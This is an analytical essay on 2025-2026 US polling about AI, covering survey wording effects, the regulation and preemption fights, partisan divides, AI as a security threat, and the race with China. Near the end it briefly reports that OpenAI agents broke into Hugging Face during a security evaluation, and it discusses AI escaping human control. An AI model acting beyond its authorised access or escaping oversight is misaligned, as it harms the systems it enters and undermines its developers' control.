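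Question order could also have made answers to the 2026 survey more negative. The Council asked people whether AI was a critical threat to the country. If they answered that before the trade-off question, they had just considered AI as a danger, with no matching list of benefits to balance it. Order effects could therefore have made the 2025 result more favourable to AI and the 2026 result less so.

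The last difference is between a short poll on technology and a long survey on foreign policy. A long questionnaire can tire people, and tired respondents tend to choose the answer that takes the least thought, which here would be "don't know". Few respondents chose "don't know" on regulation, so widespread fatigue is unlikely.

The survey's many questions about war and tariffs might instead have made people gloomier, but if so, not on every subject. Eighty-six percent said the Iran war was bad for the cost of living, yet the same respondents gave China an average of 39 on a scale from 0 to 100, up from 26 in August 2024.

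The two polls may also have reached somewhat different people. A flash poll relies on panel members who answer quickly, and they may be more comfortable with technology than those who take a week. But the two groups would have to be very different to explain the result. If half of the 2026 respondents answered quickly and resembled the flash poll's sample, with 29 percent saying "worth it" and 27 percent "not worth it", the published totals would require 13 percent of the slower half to say "worth it" and 51 percent "not worth it".

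None of these differences, except possibly question order, explains the whole change as easily as a real shift in opinion does. Opinion most likely did turn against AI, but by less than the Council's 12 points. With a margin of about 3.5 points, the Council's estimate runs from 8.5 to 15.5 points, above Gallup's eight and well above Pew's two. Gallup and Pew both offered a middle answer, so the gap doesn't prove a distortion. Someone who moves from a favourable view to a balanced one doesn't add to the negative share in those polls, but has to choose a side or say "don't know" in the Council's.

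The Council could have distinguished a change in opinion from an effect of the new wording by asking a random half of the 2026 sample the question as worded in 2025. With about 1,074 people in each half, a difference between the halves of more than about 4.3 points in the share answering "not worth it" would exceed sampling error and show that the wording mattered. The half given the old wording would also allow a cleaner comparison with 2025, though the Council would have to repeat the lists as well to rule out an order effect.

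According to its *Methodology and Acknowledgements*, the Institute for Global Affairs, another foreign policy pollster, included split-sample wording experiments in its April 2026 survey of 1,000 adults, and its charts identify any question whose changes prevent a direct comparison over time. El Baz and Bach include no such warning in their key finding about the rise from 27 percent.

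## July 2026: regulation, and how the parties differ

In the same survey, the Council asked whether there was enough regulation of "advanced technologies like AI". El Baz and Bach report that 52 percent said there was not enough, 16 percent just enough and 15 percent too much. Another 16 percent said they didn't know enough to say.

El Baz and Bach call the 52 percent a slight majority. If the 2026 survey was as large as the one in 2025, its margin of error was about 2.2 points, so the true share could be just under half. "Not enough" was clearly the most common answer, chosen by more than three times as many people as "too much".

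The question covered only the amount of regulation, not who should write it or what it should require. Someone who wanted Congress to inspect the largest AI models and someone who wanted their own state to keep AI out of hiring could both answer "not enough". That difference mattered a lot in July 2026, because politicians were arguing more about which level of government should make the rules than about whether to have them.

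### Washington against the states

The Trump administration's 2025 AI Action Plan moved federal policy away from prescriptive rules, according to RealClearPolling's *Americans See AI’s Promise. They Just Don’t Trust It*. On 2 June 2026, five weeks before the survey, the administration issued an order that modestly increased oversight of the most advanced models but kept the general approach.

Some states had meanwhile written their own rules, and the administration and its allies in Congress tried to override them through preemption, in which federal law displaces state law on the same subject. In November 2025, *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reported that Republicans in Congress were again circulating language to do this.

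Trump then acted without Congress. On 11 December 2025 he signed Executive Order 14365, directing the attorney general to form a task force whose "sole responsibility" is to challenge state AI laws. He also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for some federal broadband money. The law firm Taft explains in *Executive Order 14365* that the order overturned no state law. It relied on lawsuits, funding conditions and a proposal for Congress to legislate.

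A year later Congress still had not done so. Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026) lists the administration's efforts in the meantime. In March 2026 the White House asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". On 1 July the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) voted to seek comment on a policy statement under which federal rules would implicitly override state laws like Colorado's AI Act where they conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a civil liberties group, replied that neither the president nor the FTC has the authority to preempt state law.

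The Justice Department and Elon Musk's company xAI both sued over Colorado's 2024 AI act. In May 2026, before any court had resolved the dispute, the governor signed a replacement based on notices to consumers. EPIC said the new version dropped many safety and testing requirements. Legislators may have had their own reasons for the change, but it suggests that a state can back down under pressure even when no federal law requires it to.

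The leading bill in Congress is narrower than the executive actions. In June, Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) described a draft by Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat. They and other sponsors introduced the FRONTIER Act on 23 July, two days after the Council's fieldwork ended. It would require the largest developers to publish information about risks, submit to independent audits and report serious incidents. States could not add obligations for developers in those three areas, but they could still apply their general laws, protect minors and regulate the businesses that use AI.

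Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, found that none of the 11 had reached the House floor by mid-September. After the midterms, Trahan called for "floor preemption", in which federal law would override weaker state rules but leave stronger ones in place. Democrats are set to control both chambers from January. Klaassen, Klonick and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expect the patchwork of state laws to survive the change in control, though they think the change could lead to a federal standard.

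AI regulation will have to compete for the new Congress's attention. *Affordability vs. Accountability* (Smeltz and Dong, 2026) reports that 46 percent of Americans called it a very important priority in a Council–Ipsos poll of 20–22 November, compared with 69 percent for the cost of living and 58 percent for ending the war in Iran.

### Opposing a ban without preferring the states

The Council had asked about preemption directly in its June 2025 flash poll. The question described a law that would ban state and local governments from passing their own AI laws for ten years, so that only the federal government could regulate AI. Smeltz and El Baz report that 43 percent opposed the ban, 27 percent supported it and 29 percent didn't know enough to say. Opponents led by 16 points, about three times the margin of error for that lead.

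Few Americans want the states to take the lead in regulating AI. In the same poll, only 4 percent said state governments should be most responsible. The Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania asked a more direct question in February and March 2026. In its *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 52 percent wanted the federal government to take the lead, 15 percent wanted the states to, and 33 percent weren't sure. The share favoring the states was the same among Democrats and Republicans.

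The two results are compatible if people want the federal government to lead but don't want to forbid states from acting when it doesn't. Floor preemption would come close to this, but neither poll included a question about it. The flash poll's ten-year ban was also much broader than the FRONTIER Act, so the 43 to 27 percent result doesn't measure opinion on the bill. Supporters of federal preemption could also argue that asking about "banning" governments from passing laws makes the policy sound harsher than asking about a single national standard.

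### The case for light regulation

Trump opens the White House's December order, *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by writing that American leadership in AI will promote national and economic security and "dominance across many domains". He accuses the Biden administration of an "attempt to paralyze this industry" and presents removing barriers as the remedy. On this view, the main danger of regulation is that it prevents new products and growth, a loss that voters can't see and that isn't mentioned in a survey question about regulation.

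A separate argument against state laws is that a company offering an AI model nationwide may have to meet every state's requirements, which may conflict. The strictest large state could then set the terms for the whole country, although people elsewhere never voted for its legislators. Someone who accepts this argument can still want Congress to write strict rules.

The FRONTIER Act's sponsors take a middle position. Obernolte wants oversight that keeps pace with AI "without undermining American innovation", according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). His Republican co-sponsor Scott Franklin says that "not every AI developer should be regulated the same way", and the bill's requirements vary with the developer's size. Trump, Senator Ted Cruz and the former White House adviser David Sacks have also argued that strict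 rules could make the United States lose its technological lead, as Swartz notes in *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)*.

The Council's result is evidence against the claim that the public shares the administration's view, but a sizeable minority does. Of respondents with an opinion, 37 percent said regulation was either just enough or too much. Defenders of light regulation could argue that laws on fraud, discrimination and product safety already apply to AI, and that few respondents would have had them in mind. That may be true, but it is at least as good a reason to explain existing law to the public as it is to ignore the 52 percent.

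### More people on both sides

El Baz and Bach report that Americans "across the board" have become more likely to think regulation is insufficient. The share of all respondents who said so rose, but so did the share who said there was too much regulation. The table gives the percentages for all respondents and for opinion-holders, those who chose an answer other than "don't know".

| Answer | Everyone, June 2025 | Everyone, July 2026 | Change (points) | Opinion-holders, 2025 | Opinion-holders, 2026 |
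|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Not enough | 44 | 52 | +8 | 71 | 63 |
| Just enough | 11 | 16 | +5 | 18 | 19 |
| Too much | 7 | 15 | +8 | 11 | 18 |
| Don't know enough | 37 | 16 | −21 | | |

In 2025, about six people said there was not enough regulation of AI for each one who said there was too much. In 2026, the ratio was about three and a half to one. Among people with an opinion, the share who said "not enough" fell eight points. If the 2026 survey was as precise as the previous annual survey, that fall is nearly twice its margin of error, so it is probably not due to chance.

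The share of people answering "don't know" fell by 21 points. If the people who newly gave an opinion had split the way opinion-holders did in 2025, about 59 percent of the public would have said "not enough" in 2026 and 9 percent "too much". If nobody with an opinion in 2025 changed it, the newcomers added eight points each to "not enough" and "too much" and five to "just enough". The totals would also fit if most newcomers said "not enough" while some people who had said so in 2025 changed their minds.

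Newcomers could plausibly be less keen on regulation. The people who felt able to judge the regulation of AI and quantum computing in 2025 may have been those who had worried about it, while people with milder feelings said they didn't know. Alternatively, Trump's campaign against state laws may have persuaded some of his supporters that regulation had gone too far. If so, the rise in "too much" answers should be largest among MAGA Republicans.

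It may also matter that the question seems to have dropped quantum computing, because someone might easily think there was no regulation of quantum computing but plenty of talk about regulating AI.

Annenberg's two 2026 surveys provide a check on the most recent part of this period, because they covered largely the same people. The first reached 1,330 adults in February and March, and the second reached 1,320 between 16 June and 19 July, almost up to the end of the Council's fieldwork. Of these, 1,241 people took part in both. The share who said the government had done too little to regulate AI went from 65 to 68 percent. Among those interviewed twice, the average rise was 3.4 points, with a confidence interval from −0.3 to 7.1, so there may have been no change. The share who said "too much" was 8 percent both times.

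The method can detect large shifts, since opposition to new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 percent between the same two waves. If the doubling of "too much" responses in the Council's polls was a real change in opinion, it probably either happened before February 2026 or went undetected because Annenberg asked what the government had done, not how much regulation there was.

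El Baz and Bach suggest that demand for regulation grew because more people now use AI. Annenberg's results give this little support. In the summer, 63 percent of heavy users said the government had done too little, compared with 70 percent of light users and 71 percent of people who hadn't used AI in the past month. If personal use increased demand for regulation, heavy users should have been the most likely to say this, but they were the least likely, though the differences are within sampling error. People may instead want more rules because they see employers, schools and companies using AI, a possibility El Baz and Bach also mention.

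### More knowledgeable or more opinionated?

El Baz and Bach base their claim that the public has become more knowledgeable about AI on a fall in "don't know" answers about regulation, but the share of "don't know" answers to the trade-off question barely changed.

A defender of the claim could reply that a year of news about state laws and executive orders taught people enough to judge regulation, while learning more about AI left some of them less sure whether its benefits are worth the risks.

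However, people can also form an opinion on regulation without learning anything about AI. A Republican or a Democrat can pick an answer just from hearing that Trump opposes state AI laws, and so can someone who distrusts large companies in every industry. The fall from 37 to 16 percent shows that more people were willing to answer, but not that they knew more about AI.

Willingness to answer also varies greatly by question. In Annenberg's spring survey, only 1 percent were unsure whether the government had done too little, too much or the right amount, while 33 percent were unsure whether Washington or the states should lead. The same people answered both questions, with the same knowledge of AI. Annenberg's respondents also didn't report hearing more about AI as the year went on. In the spring, 78 percent said they had heard at least a moderate amount, compared with 76 percent in the summer.

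Factual questions would test people's knowledge better. In July 2026 the University of Wisconsin–Madison (2026) asked people about errors by AI chatbots. About 66 percent knew that AI can answer a factual question wrongly, but fewer than half had heard people say that it can "hallucinate", the usual term for making things up. Repeating such questions each year would show whether knowledge was growing.

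### Divisions inside the parties

El Baz and Bach describe the view that there is not enough regulation as a "partisan consensus". Sixty percent of Democrats, 51 percent of Independents and 45 percent of Republicans held it. "Not enough" was the most common answer in all three groups, but most Republicans did not choose it, and the gap between Democrats and Republicans was 15 points.

The differences are larger when the parties are split into factions. The next table ranks the Council's four party factions and Independents by the share who said there was not enough regulation.

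| Group | Not enough regulation (%) |
|---|---|
| Liberal Democrats | 70 |
| Non-MAGA Republicans | 54 |
| Independents | 51 |
| Moderate or conservative Democrats | 43 |
| MAGA Republicans | 40 |

Views on regulation did not divide along party lines. Moderate and conservative Democrats were 27 points less likely than liberal Democrats to say there was not enough regulation, and only three points more likely than MAGA Republicans. Non-MAGA Republicans were 11 points more likely to say so than moderate and conservative Democrats. On China, by contrast, the two Democratic groups were only eight points apart.

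Because these groups are small, some of the differences could be due to chance. In a February 2026 poll by AP-NORC (2026), the margin of error was ±4.0 points for all 1,133 adults but ±6.4 for the 378 Republicans.

Assuming the same design effect as in the Council's previous annual survey, the 11-point gap between non-MAGA Republicans and the more moderate Democrats exceeds sampling error if each group had at least about 170 respondents. An annual survey of about 2,100 people would probably have reached that many, but a flash poll of 1,000 might not have. The three-point gaps between moderate Democrats and MAGA Republicans, and between non-MAGA Republicans and Independents, are too small to be meaningful. The 27-point division among Democrats is far too large to be due to chance, and the 14-point division among Republicans is very probably too large as well.

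The three Democratic percentages fit together if liberals were about 63 percent of Democrats, so the party's 60 percent mostly reflects the liberal view.

A low share saying "not enough" doesn't mean that a group opposes regulation. Moderate Democrats may have chosen "don't know" or "just enough" while MAGA Republicans chose "too much", and the two groups would still look alike in the table. But the low share does mean that a Democratic politician who promises stricter AI rules can't assume the party's moderates want them.

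### Similar worries, different strength

On the other two AI questions, El Baz and Bach report that Democrats were more likely than Republicans and Independents to say that the risks are not worth the benefits and that AI is a critical threat. This seems to conflict with other surveys that found little difference between the parties. *Both Republicans and Democrats are more concerned than excited about AI* (2026) reports that 50 percent of Republicans and 51 percent of Democrats told Pew Research Center in June 2025 that they were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life. Republicans had been the more concerned party since 2021.

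The parties having moved apart since then does not fully explain the conflict. The University of Wisconsin–Madison survey, conducted in the same month as the Council's, found that 84 percent of Republicans and 85 percent of Democrats considered AI at least somewhat risky for society. But in September 2026, YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* reported that 53 percent of Democrats and 29 percent of Republicans called AI's risks "very serious".

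The pollsters counted different things, which can explain much of this. The Wisconsin figure includes everyone from mildly to severely worried, so a mildly worried Republican counts as much as an alarmed Democrat. YouGov's figure covers only the most worried, and the Council's "critical threat" is also a top rating, so both would show differences in the strength of concern that a broader measure would miss.

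The parties also differ on policy questions, including in Navigator Research's *More Anxious than Hopeful, Most Americans Want More Regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), an October survey by a Democratic-aligned polling project. The table compares the results in percent.

| Survey and answer | Democrats | Independents | Republicans | Democrats minus Republicans |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, June 2025: more concerned than excited | 51 | | 50 | +1 |
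| Wisconsin, July 2026: AI at least somewhat risky | 85 | 87 | 84 | +1 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026: negative impact on the US | 41 | 46 | 36 | +5 |
| YouGov, September 2026: risks very serious | 53 | 45 | 29 | +24 |
| Council, July 2026: not enough regulation | 60 | 51 | 45 | +15 |
| Annenberg, June–July 2026: government has done too little | 80 | 61 | 58 | +22 |
| Navigator, October 2026: want more regulation | 74 | 56 | 61 | +13 |

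Annenberg's two rows are the most useful because the same people answered both questions. Democrats and Republicans differed by only five points, less than the margin of error, on whether AI will harm the country over the next ten years, but by 22 points on whether the government had done too little about it. The parties evidently disagree more about regulation than about AI's overall effect.

The results for Independents are less reliable. Annenberg counts people who lean towards a party as members of it, which left only 157 Independents in the summer wave. For the spring wave, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's press release, *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI's Impact*, put the share of Independents who said "too little" at 72 percent, while the full results give 61. With about 160 people and a margin of error of roughly ten points, neither figure is precise enough for a close comparison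 with the parties.

The gap on regulation may partly reflect which party holds the presidency. Saying in 2026 that the government has done too little also means criticising the Trump administration, which Democrats are likely to do more readily than Republicans. Annenberg's question mentions the government, so it is more likely than the Council's to prompt that reaction. In the Council's 2023 survey, under Joe Biden, Republicans were the more worried party, which fits this explanation. Pew Research Center's *In a shift, Democrats are now more skeptical than the GOP* reports that by February 2026 Democrats had become less confident than Republicans in the government's ability to regulate AI.

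Feelings about Trump could also explain why MAGA Republicans want less regulation than other Republicans. They don't explain why liberal Democrats differ so much from moderate ones, since neither group has much reason to defend his policies. General attitudes to regulation probably play a part there, because liberals tend to favour more government control of business in most industries. Their view of AI regulation may have little to do with AI itself.

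Many people who are optimistic about AI also support regulating it. In Annenberg's spring survey, 43 percent of those who expected AI to have a very positive impact said the government had done too little, compared with 83 percent of those who expected a very negative one. Voice of the People's *Common Ground 2026* (2026) reports that large majorities of both Democrats and Republicans in competitive states and districts favoured a federal agency to monitor and regulate AI.

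Neither party has yet gained a clear advantage on AI. In an April 2026 Fox News poll, 51 percent of registered voters said Democrats would handle AI better and 46 percent said Republicans would, a difference within the margin of error. Thirteen percent of Republicans picked the Democrats. When Annenberg asked whether Kamala Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump, 73 percent of Democrats and 8 percent of Republicans said yes. That 65-point gap was the smallest of the eight issues in the survey, but it is still large, and it shows that opinions on AI divide sharply by party when a question names politicians.

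The parties also disagree about whether the United States should regulate AI independently or coordinate with other countries. In a May 2026 Fox News poll, registered voters favoured coordination by 51 to 49 percent. Six in ten Democrats preferred coordination, while six in ten Republicans wanted the country to act independently.

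## July 2026: AI as a threat to the country and a contest with China

In the Council's July 2026 survey, 51 percent of Americans rated AI a critical threat to the vital interests of the United States in the next ten years. The margin of error is about two points, so the true share could be slightly above or below half, and El Baz and Bach call it half.

AI outranked two older worries. Kafura reports that 41 percent called China's territorial ambitions a critical threat, down from 52 percent in 2022. In *Fewer Americans See Immigration as Critical Threat; Two-Thirds Back Citizenship Path*, Kafura (2026) reports that 35 percent said the same of large numbers of immigrants and refugees coming into the country.

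The ten-point gap between AI and China's territorial ambitions is too large to be due to chance. When the same people rate two threats, the margin on the gap is widest if nobody calls both of them critical. If the 2026 survey was as precise as the 2025 one, which was equivalent to a simple random sample of 2,007 people, that widest margin is

1.96 × √((0.51 + 0.41 − 0.10²) / 2,007) = 0.042, or 4.2 percentage points.

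Three ratings are too few to show where AI ranked on the whole list. The Council's July 2025 list had 12 threats and did not include AI. According to the Chicago Council on Global Affairs' *Americans Sound the Alarm over Corruption and Democratic Erosion*, the highest ratings that year were for government corruption (73 percent), weakening democracy (65 percent) and international terrorism (55 percent). A rating of 51 percent would have tied AI for fourth place with Iran's nuclear program and technological advances in warfare. But six of the 12 threats were rated between 49 and 51 percent, so a rating of 48 percent would have put AI tenth.

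The other ratings may also have changed by 2026, though immigration's only fell from 36 percent in July 2025 to 35 percent. Kafura compares the 35 percent with 50 percent in 2024, but nearly all of that fall had happened by July 2025.

In 2026, more Americans saw a critical threat in AI than in China's territorial ambitions, but this doesn't show that they feared AI more than China. The 41 percent who called those ambitions a critical threat were answering a narrower question than the Council asked in 2025, when 50 percent said the same of "the development of China as a world power". Someone who isn't much concerned about Taiwan could still be very concerned about Chinese industry or Chinese AI.

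### What people may have feared

Most of the threats on the Council's list name a country, an event or a condition, such as Russia's military power or a global economic downturn. AI is a technology, and people can fear it for very different reasons. Some respondents may have thought of Chinese cyberattacks, and others of American companies with too much power, losing their jobs, or AI systems that humans can no longer control. The 51 percent figure counts them all together.

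People who fear Chinese AI may want American companies to go faster, while people who fear losing control of AI may want every company to slow down. Both sides of the argument over an AI race can therefore cite the 51 percent.

In 2025, 52 percent of Republicans and the same share of Democrats called technological advances in warfare a critical threat. In 2026, Democrats were more worried about AI than Republicans were. The parties might have been closer together if most people had pictured AI as a weapon, but this is weak evidence because the two questions were asked a year apart and worded differently.

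Other polls asked about particular dangers. In Quinnipiac University's September 2026 poll, 73 percent of respondents were concerned that AI could threaten human survival. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were much more worried about people using AI to harm others. In the Council's 2025 flash poll, misinformation ranked first among five listed threats.

*American Views on AI, National Security in 5 Charts*, by Vigers and Lall, reports that 87 percent of Americans thought foreign governments were at least somewhat likely to use AI to attack the United States within 20 years. The figure comes from a 2025 survey Gallup conducted with the Special Competitive Studies Project, a group that works on American competitiveness in technology. Semafor covered the result in October 2025 in *Americans widely expect AI-fueled attacks, poll finds*.

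The 87 percent combines 43 percent who said "very likely" with 44 percent who said "somewhat likely". The Council's 51 percent counts only the top answer on its scale, so Gallup's 43 percent is the fairer comparison. Gallup also asked how likely an attack was, not how bad it would be. A person could consider an attack, such as an AI-assisted attempt to break into a government network, almost certain without considering it a critical threat.

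People who expect foreign attacks don't necessarily think AI is bad for American security overall. In the same Gallup survey, 41 percent said AI would make national security risks worse and 37 percent said it would make them better. More people thought AI would improve military threat detection and intelligence analysis than thought it would harm them. Between 20 and 32 percent said they didn't know, depending on the military task.

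### What specialists expect

Two 2026 surveys of specialists separated dangers that the Council's rating combines. Neither used a random sample, so their percentages describe only the people who answered and have no meaningful margin of error.

The Institute for Security and Technology (IST), a think tank, surveyed 111 national security practitioners between 30 April and 15 July. *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026) reports that 87 percent had worked for the US government, and that half of all respondents had done so for ten years or more. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for limits on the most powerful AI systems, supported the survey.

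Seventy-two percent of the practitioners ranked misuse by adversaries among the top three threats from advanced AI, and 51 percent included automated disinformation. Thirty-nine percent chose security weaknesses in AI systems, and the same share chose humans gradually handing over decisions to AI. Fifty-four percent thought AI would raise the risk of escalation between the United States and China.

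The practitioners disagreed widely about how likely AI is to operate outside human control within ten years. Their median estimate was 33 percent, and the middle half of the answers ran from 15 to 75 percent. Tkeshelashvili describes the respondents in *What 111 National Security Practitioners and Policymakers Actually Think About Artificial Intelligence* as "very confident" that this will happen (Mauro, 2026), but a median of 33 percent doesn't fit that description.

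Another of the survey's headline results needs a similar correction. Of those who answered both questions, 61 percent put the risk of an AI catastrophe "at or above" the level they found acceptable. That group includes people whose two answers matched, such as someone who estimated the risk at 1 percent and would accept 1 percent. Unless no one gave matching answers, fewer than 61 percent thought the risk was too high, though Tkeshelashvili and colleagues write elsewhere that most respondents think it exceeds their limit.

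In the survey's foreword, the retired general Jack Shanahan and IST's chief executive, Philip Reiner, present the sample size as a protection against bias. A larger sample reduces chance error, but it can't correct for who agreed to take part. People who were worried about advanced AI may have been more willing to answer more than 70 questions about it. The survey is therefore better evidence of how experienced officials rank the dangers than of how many officials hold a given view.

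The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a think tank with no connection to the Chicago Council, ran a survey about the world in 2035. It received 362 responses between 30 April and 16 June, mostly from its own members, and 237 people answered every section. Brandt and Segal report in *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* that more than 80 percent expected little coherence in how countries govern AI. Only 5 percent thought domestic institutions were keeping pace.

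The CFR respondents believed that putting AI into military systems makes war between great powers more likely. Their reasons included loss of control over autonomous systems, faster cyberattacks and rushed decisions that lead to miscalculation, all of which could lead to a war that neither side wants.

Forty-six percent of respondents expected only two or three actors to be able to build the most advanced AI, and 54 percent expected dozens. The number of actors matters for any race between the United States and China, because a lead is worth less if many others can soon catch up.

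Answers differed widely by age. Among respondents aged 65 and over, 32 percent expected that the ability would stay concentrated, compared with 61 percent of those aged 35 to 49. The oldest group made up 41 percent of those who gave their age. About 57 percent of the other two large age groups combined expected concentration, so the narrow majority that expected dozens of builders depends on the age mix of CFR's members.

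In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI’s Future. Here Are the Takeaways*, Brandt and Segal write that over 70 percent of the experts consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change. The full results support only the weaker claim that over 70 percent thought an accident would make governance more coherent if one happened. Over 70 percent thought the same of a binding treaty. The experts were judging the effect of each event, not choosing the most likely trigger.

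The Council on Foreign Relations separately surveyed more than 600 American foreign policy experts about conflicts that could break out or worsen in 2026. Their concerns included an AI-enabled cyberattack on US infrastructure and a crisis between China and Taiwan.

Both 2026 surveys on AI came before one of the year's most serious AI incidents became widely known. In July, OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a security evaluation. OpenAI published an account on 21 July, six days after IST stopped collecting answers. The Chicago Council's fieldwork ended the day the account came out, so few of the people behind the 51 percent can have read it.

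### Warmer feelings towards China

In their introduction, El Baz and Bach write that competition between the United States and China has driven much of the recent progress in AI, but this is not a survey result. Competition among American companies has also been a strong force, and the survey can't show which mattered more.

The public's view of China was meanwhile becoming friendlier. China's average rating on the Council's 100-point scale rose in every party group:

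| Group | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Democrats | 29 | 45 |
| Independents | 27 | 42 |
| Republicans | 20 | 31 |
| All adults | 26 | 39 |

An average of 39 is still on the cold side of the scale, but other answers moved in the same direction. Support for cooperation grew, and the share who favoured using US troops if China invaded Taiwan fell from a peak of 52 percent in 2021 to 38 percent.

Kafura notes that the change matches Trump's approach since he met Xi Jinping in Beijing in May 2026. But most MAGA Republicans still want to limit China's power, so loyalty to Trump can't be the main explanation. Prices may have contributed. Smeltz and colleagues report that 76 percent thought the tariffs on Chinese imports had been bad for the cost of living. People who want cheaper goods have a reason to favour cooperation, even if they trust the Chinese government no more than before.

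The key findings of the Council's briefs on AI and on China include no question about an AI race, exports of AI chips or agreements with China on AI. None of its other 2026 briefs is about any of these topics. The answers don't show that the 57 percent who favour cooperation also want it on AI, since people can want more trade in ordinary goods and still oppose exporting the best chips. In the Council's 2025 survey, majorities wanted to keep the American edge in high technology and to stop companies selling sensitive technology to China.

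### Who leads, and how much it matters

Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports on a survey of 3,488 adults from 22–28 June 2026, less than two weeks before the Council began interviewing. Thirty-six percent said China was more advanced in developing AI, 12 percent said the United States was, and 18 percent said the two were about equal. Most of the rest were unsure.

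The most common answer, that China is ahead, was probably wrong. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues cite Stanford University's 2026 AI Index, which puts the best American models about three points ahead of the best Chinese ones, down from 17 points in 2023. Given how quickly the gap has narrowed, it isn't surprising that many people think China has overtaken the United States. Chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to say China was ahead, at 36 percent each.

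Pew also asked how important it is for the United States to be the world's leader in developing AI. The table gives the answers in percent.

| Group | Extremely or very important | Somewhat important | Not too or not at all important |
|---|---|---|---|
| All adults | 43 | 34 | 22 |
| Republicans and leaners | 54 | 32 | 14 |
| Democrats and leaners | 34 | 35 | 29 |
| Ages 18–29 | 26 | 37 | 36 |
| Ages 30–49 | 37 | 35 | 25 |
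| Ages 50–64 | 51 | 33 | 16 |
| Ages 65 and over | 56 | 30 | 11 |

The youngest and oldest adults differ by 30 points, more than the 20 points between the parties. Young adults may care less about leading in AI because they are less worried about China. The Chicago Council on Global Affairs found in an earlier brief, *Gen Z Isn't Concerned About China*, that most younger Americans don't see China as a critical threat and prefer cooperation.

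The same opinion can look strong or weak depending on which answers a headline figure includes. Gallup reported in 2025 that 79 percent considered it important for the United States to have more advanced AI than other countries. Pew's 43 percent leaves out people who said "somewhat important", and including them brings it to 77 percent. If Gallup's figure also covers more than one degree of importance, the two surveys differ by only two percentage points.

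Neither question mentions a tradeoff. Most people would like their country to lead in a technology if they don't have to give anything up for it, so these results can't show how much risk or how few rules Americans would accept for the US to lead.

### Racing and restraint

The argument for racing is that AI will shape military and economic power, and China will keep developing it whatever the United States does. American restraint would therefore change only who has the best version of a dangerous technology. A country that fell behind could face weapons and cyberattacks it couldn't match and would have little influence over any international rules.

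Trump has said that the United States is "in a race to achieve global dominance in artificial intelligence". Pew Research Center notes that Joe Biden made part of the same argument when he stressed the need to keep AI technology from adversaries who could use it for cyberattacks or to strengthen their armed forces. The Defense Department went further in its January 2026 AI strategy, writing that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", where alignment means getting an AI system to do what its makers intend.

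Supporters can point to recent evidence that rivals are working together. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe an investigation by The Insider, Der Spiegel and Le Monde, published in July 2026, into military cooperation between China and Russia. Russia reportedly gave China combat data from Ukraine in exchange for AI capacity, and Ukrainian intelligence believes a Russian drone now in use has already benefited from the exchange.

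The argument for restraint begins with the dangers of a country's own AI. A model that escapes its developers' control could harm Americans even if its developers are American. Racing makes such an accident more likely because it gives each side a reason to cut testing short. It also makes each side more suspicious of the other. Most of the IST practitioners thought AI would raise the risk of escalation, and this suspicion is one way it could.

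Some of the people building AI share this worry. In the summer of 2026, more than 1,000 researchers and engineers at leading AI companies signed an open letter warning that AI could develop faster than their ability to understand or control it. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop tools for deliberately pacing the automation of AI research. Making the effort international addresses part of the case for racing, because a slowdown that includes China would not give China the lead.

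The disagreement depends on whether China would keep an agreement and whether anyone could verify that it had. A supporter of racing can argue that secret development would be hard to detect and that the side that cheated would gain the most. A supporter of restraint can reply that some rules make sense even without an agreement. Ninety-six percent of the IST practitioners said a human must make any decision to use nuclear weapons, and the United States loses little by following that rule even if China does not.

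How much safety rules would slow developers down also matters. A two-week independent audit would barely reduce even a narrow lead, but if the rules delayed every new model by a year, China could plausibly catch up. People making either argument often skip this question and assume that any gain in speed or safety means an equal loss in the other.

The specialists ranked misuse by adversaries as the top threat, but this doesn't settle whether the United States should race to develop AI. Racing seems to make sense if adversaries misuse their own models. If they instead steal an American model or download one that its developer has released, faster development would give them better tools, and stronger security at American companies would do more good than a larger lead.

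### How the wording tilts the answer

Several pollsters have asked Americans to choose between speed and caution on AI. In every poll, more people chose caution, but the margin varied widely, and each question made one side easier to choose.

In December 2025, Fox News asked registered voters to choose between a careful approach to AI, to manage potential risks to the country, and rapid advancement, to stay ahead of countries like China. *Voters say go slow on AI development* (Balara, 2025) reports that eight in ten chose the careful approach and two in ten the rapid one. Majorities in every group favoured caution.

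Few people object to being careful, and this question didn't include any possible downside of caution. A voter could choose it believing that careful American companies would stay ahead anyway. The result is good evidence that voters reject speed for its own sake, but weaker evidence that they would let China take the lead.

Gallup's 2025 question instead mentioned a drawback of developing AI quickly. Nine percent wanted the government to develop AI as quickly as possible even if that meant fewer rules for safety and data security. Support for keeping the rules ranged from 79 percent among Republicans and Independents to 88 percent among Democrats. Mentioning data security probably raised support for the rules, because people who don't worry about advanced AI may still worry about their bank details.

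In April 2026, the polling company Change Research asked 2,702 registered voters whether they would want stricter AI rules even if the United States might lose its lead to China. Swartz reports that a majority did, and that more Republicans supported the rules than opposed them. In a March 2025 poll, a majority had also preferred stricter rules, even if they made American companies less competitive globally. Most voters in that poll still supported keeping the American lead and slowing China's AI development.

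This is the most useful of the three results because the question names China as the possible winner. But the question is worded as though the United States has a lead to lose, and in Pew's survey two months later, only 12 percent of adults thought it was ahead. Someone who believes that China already leads would see no American lead for stricter rules to put at risk. The word "potentially" further reduces the stated downside of stricter rules.

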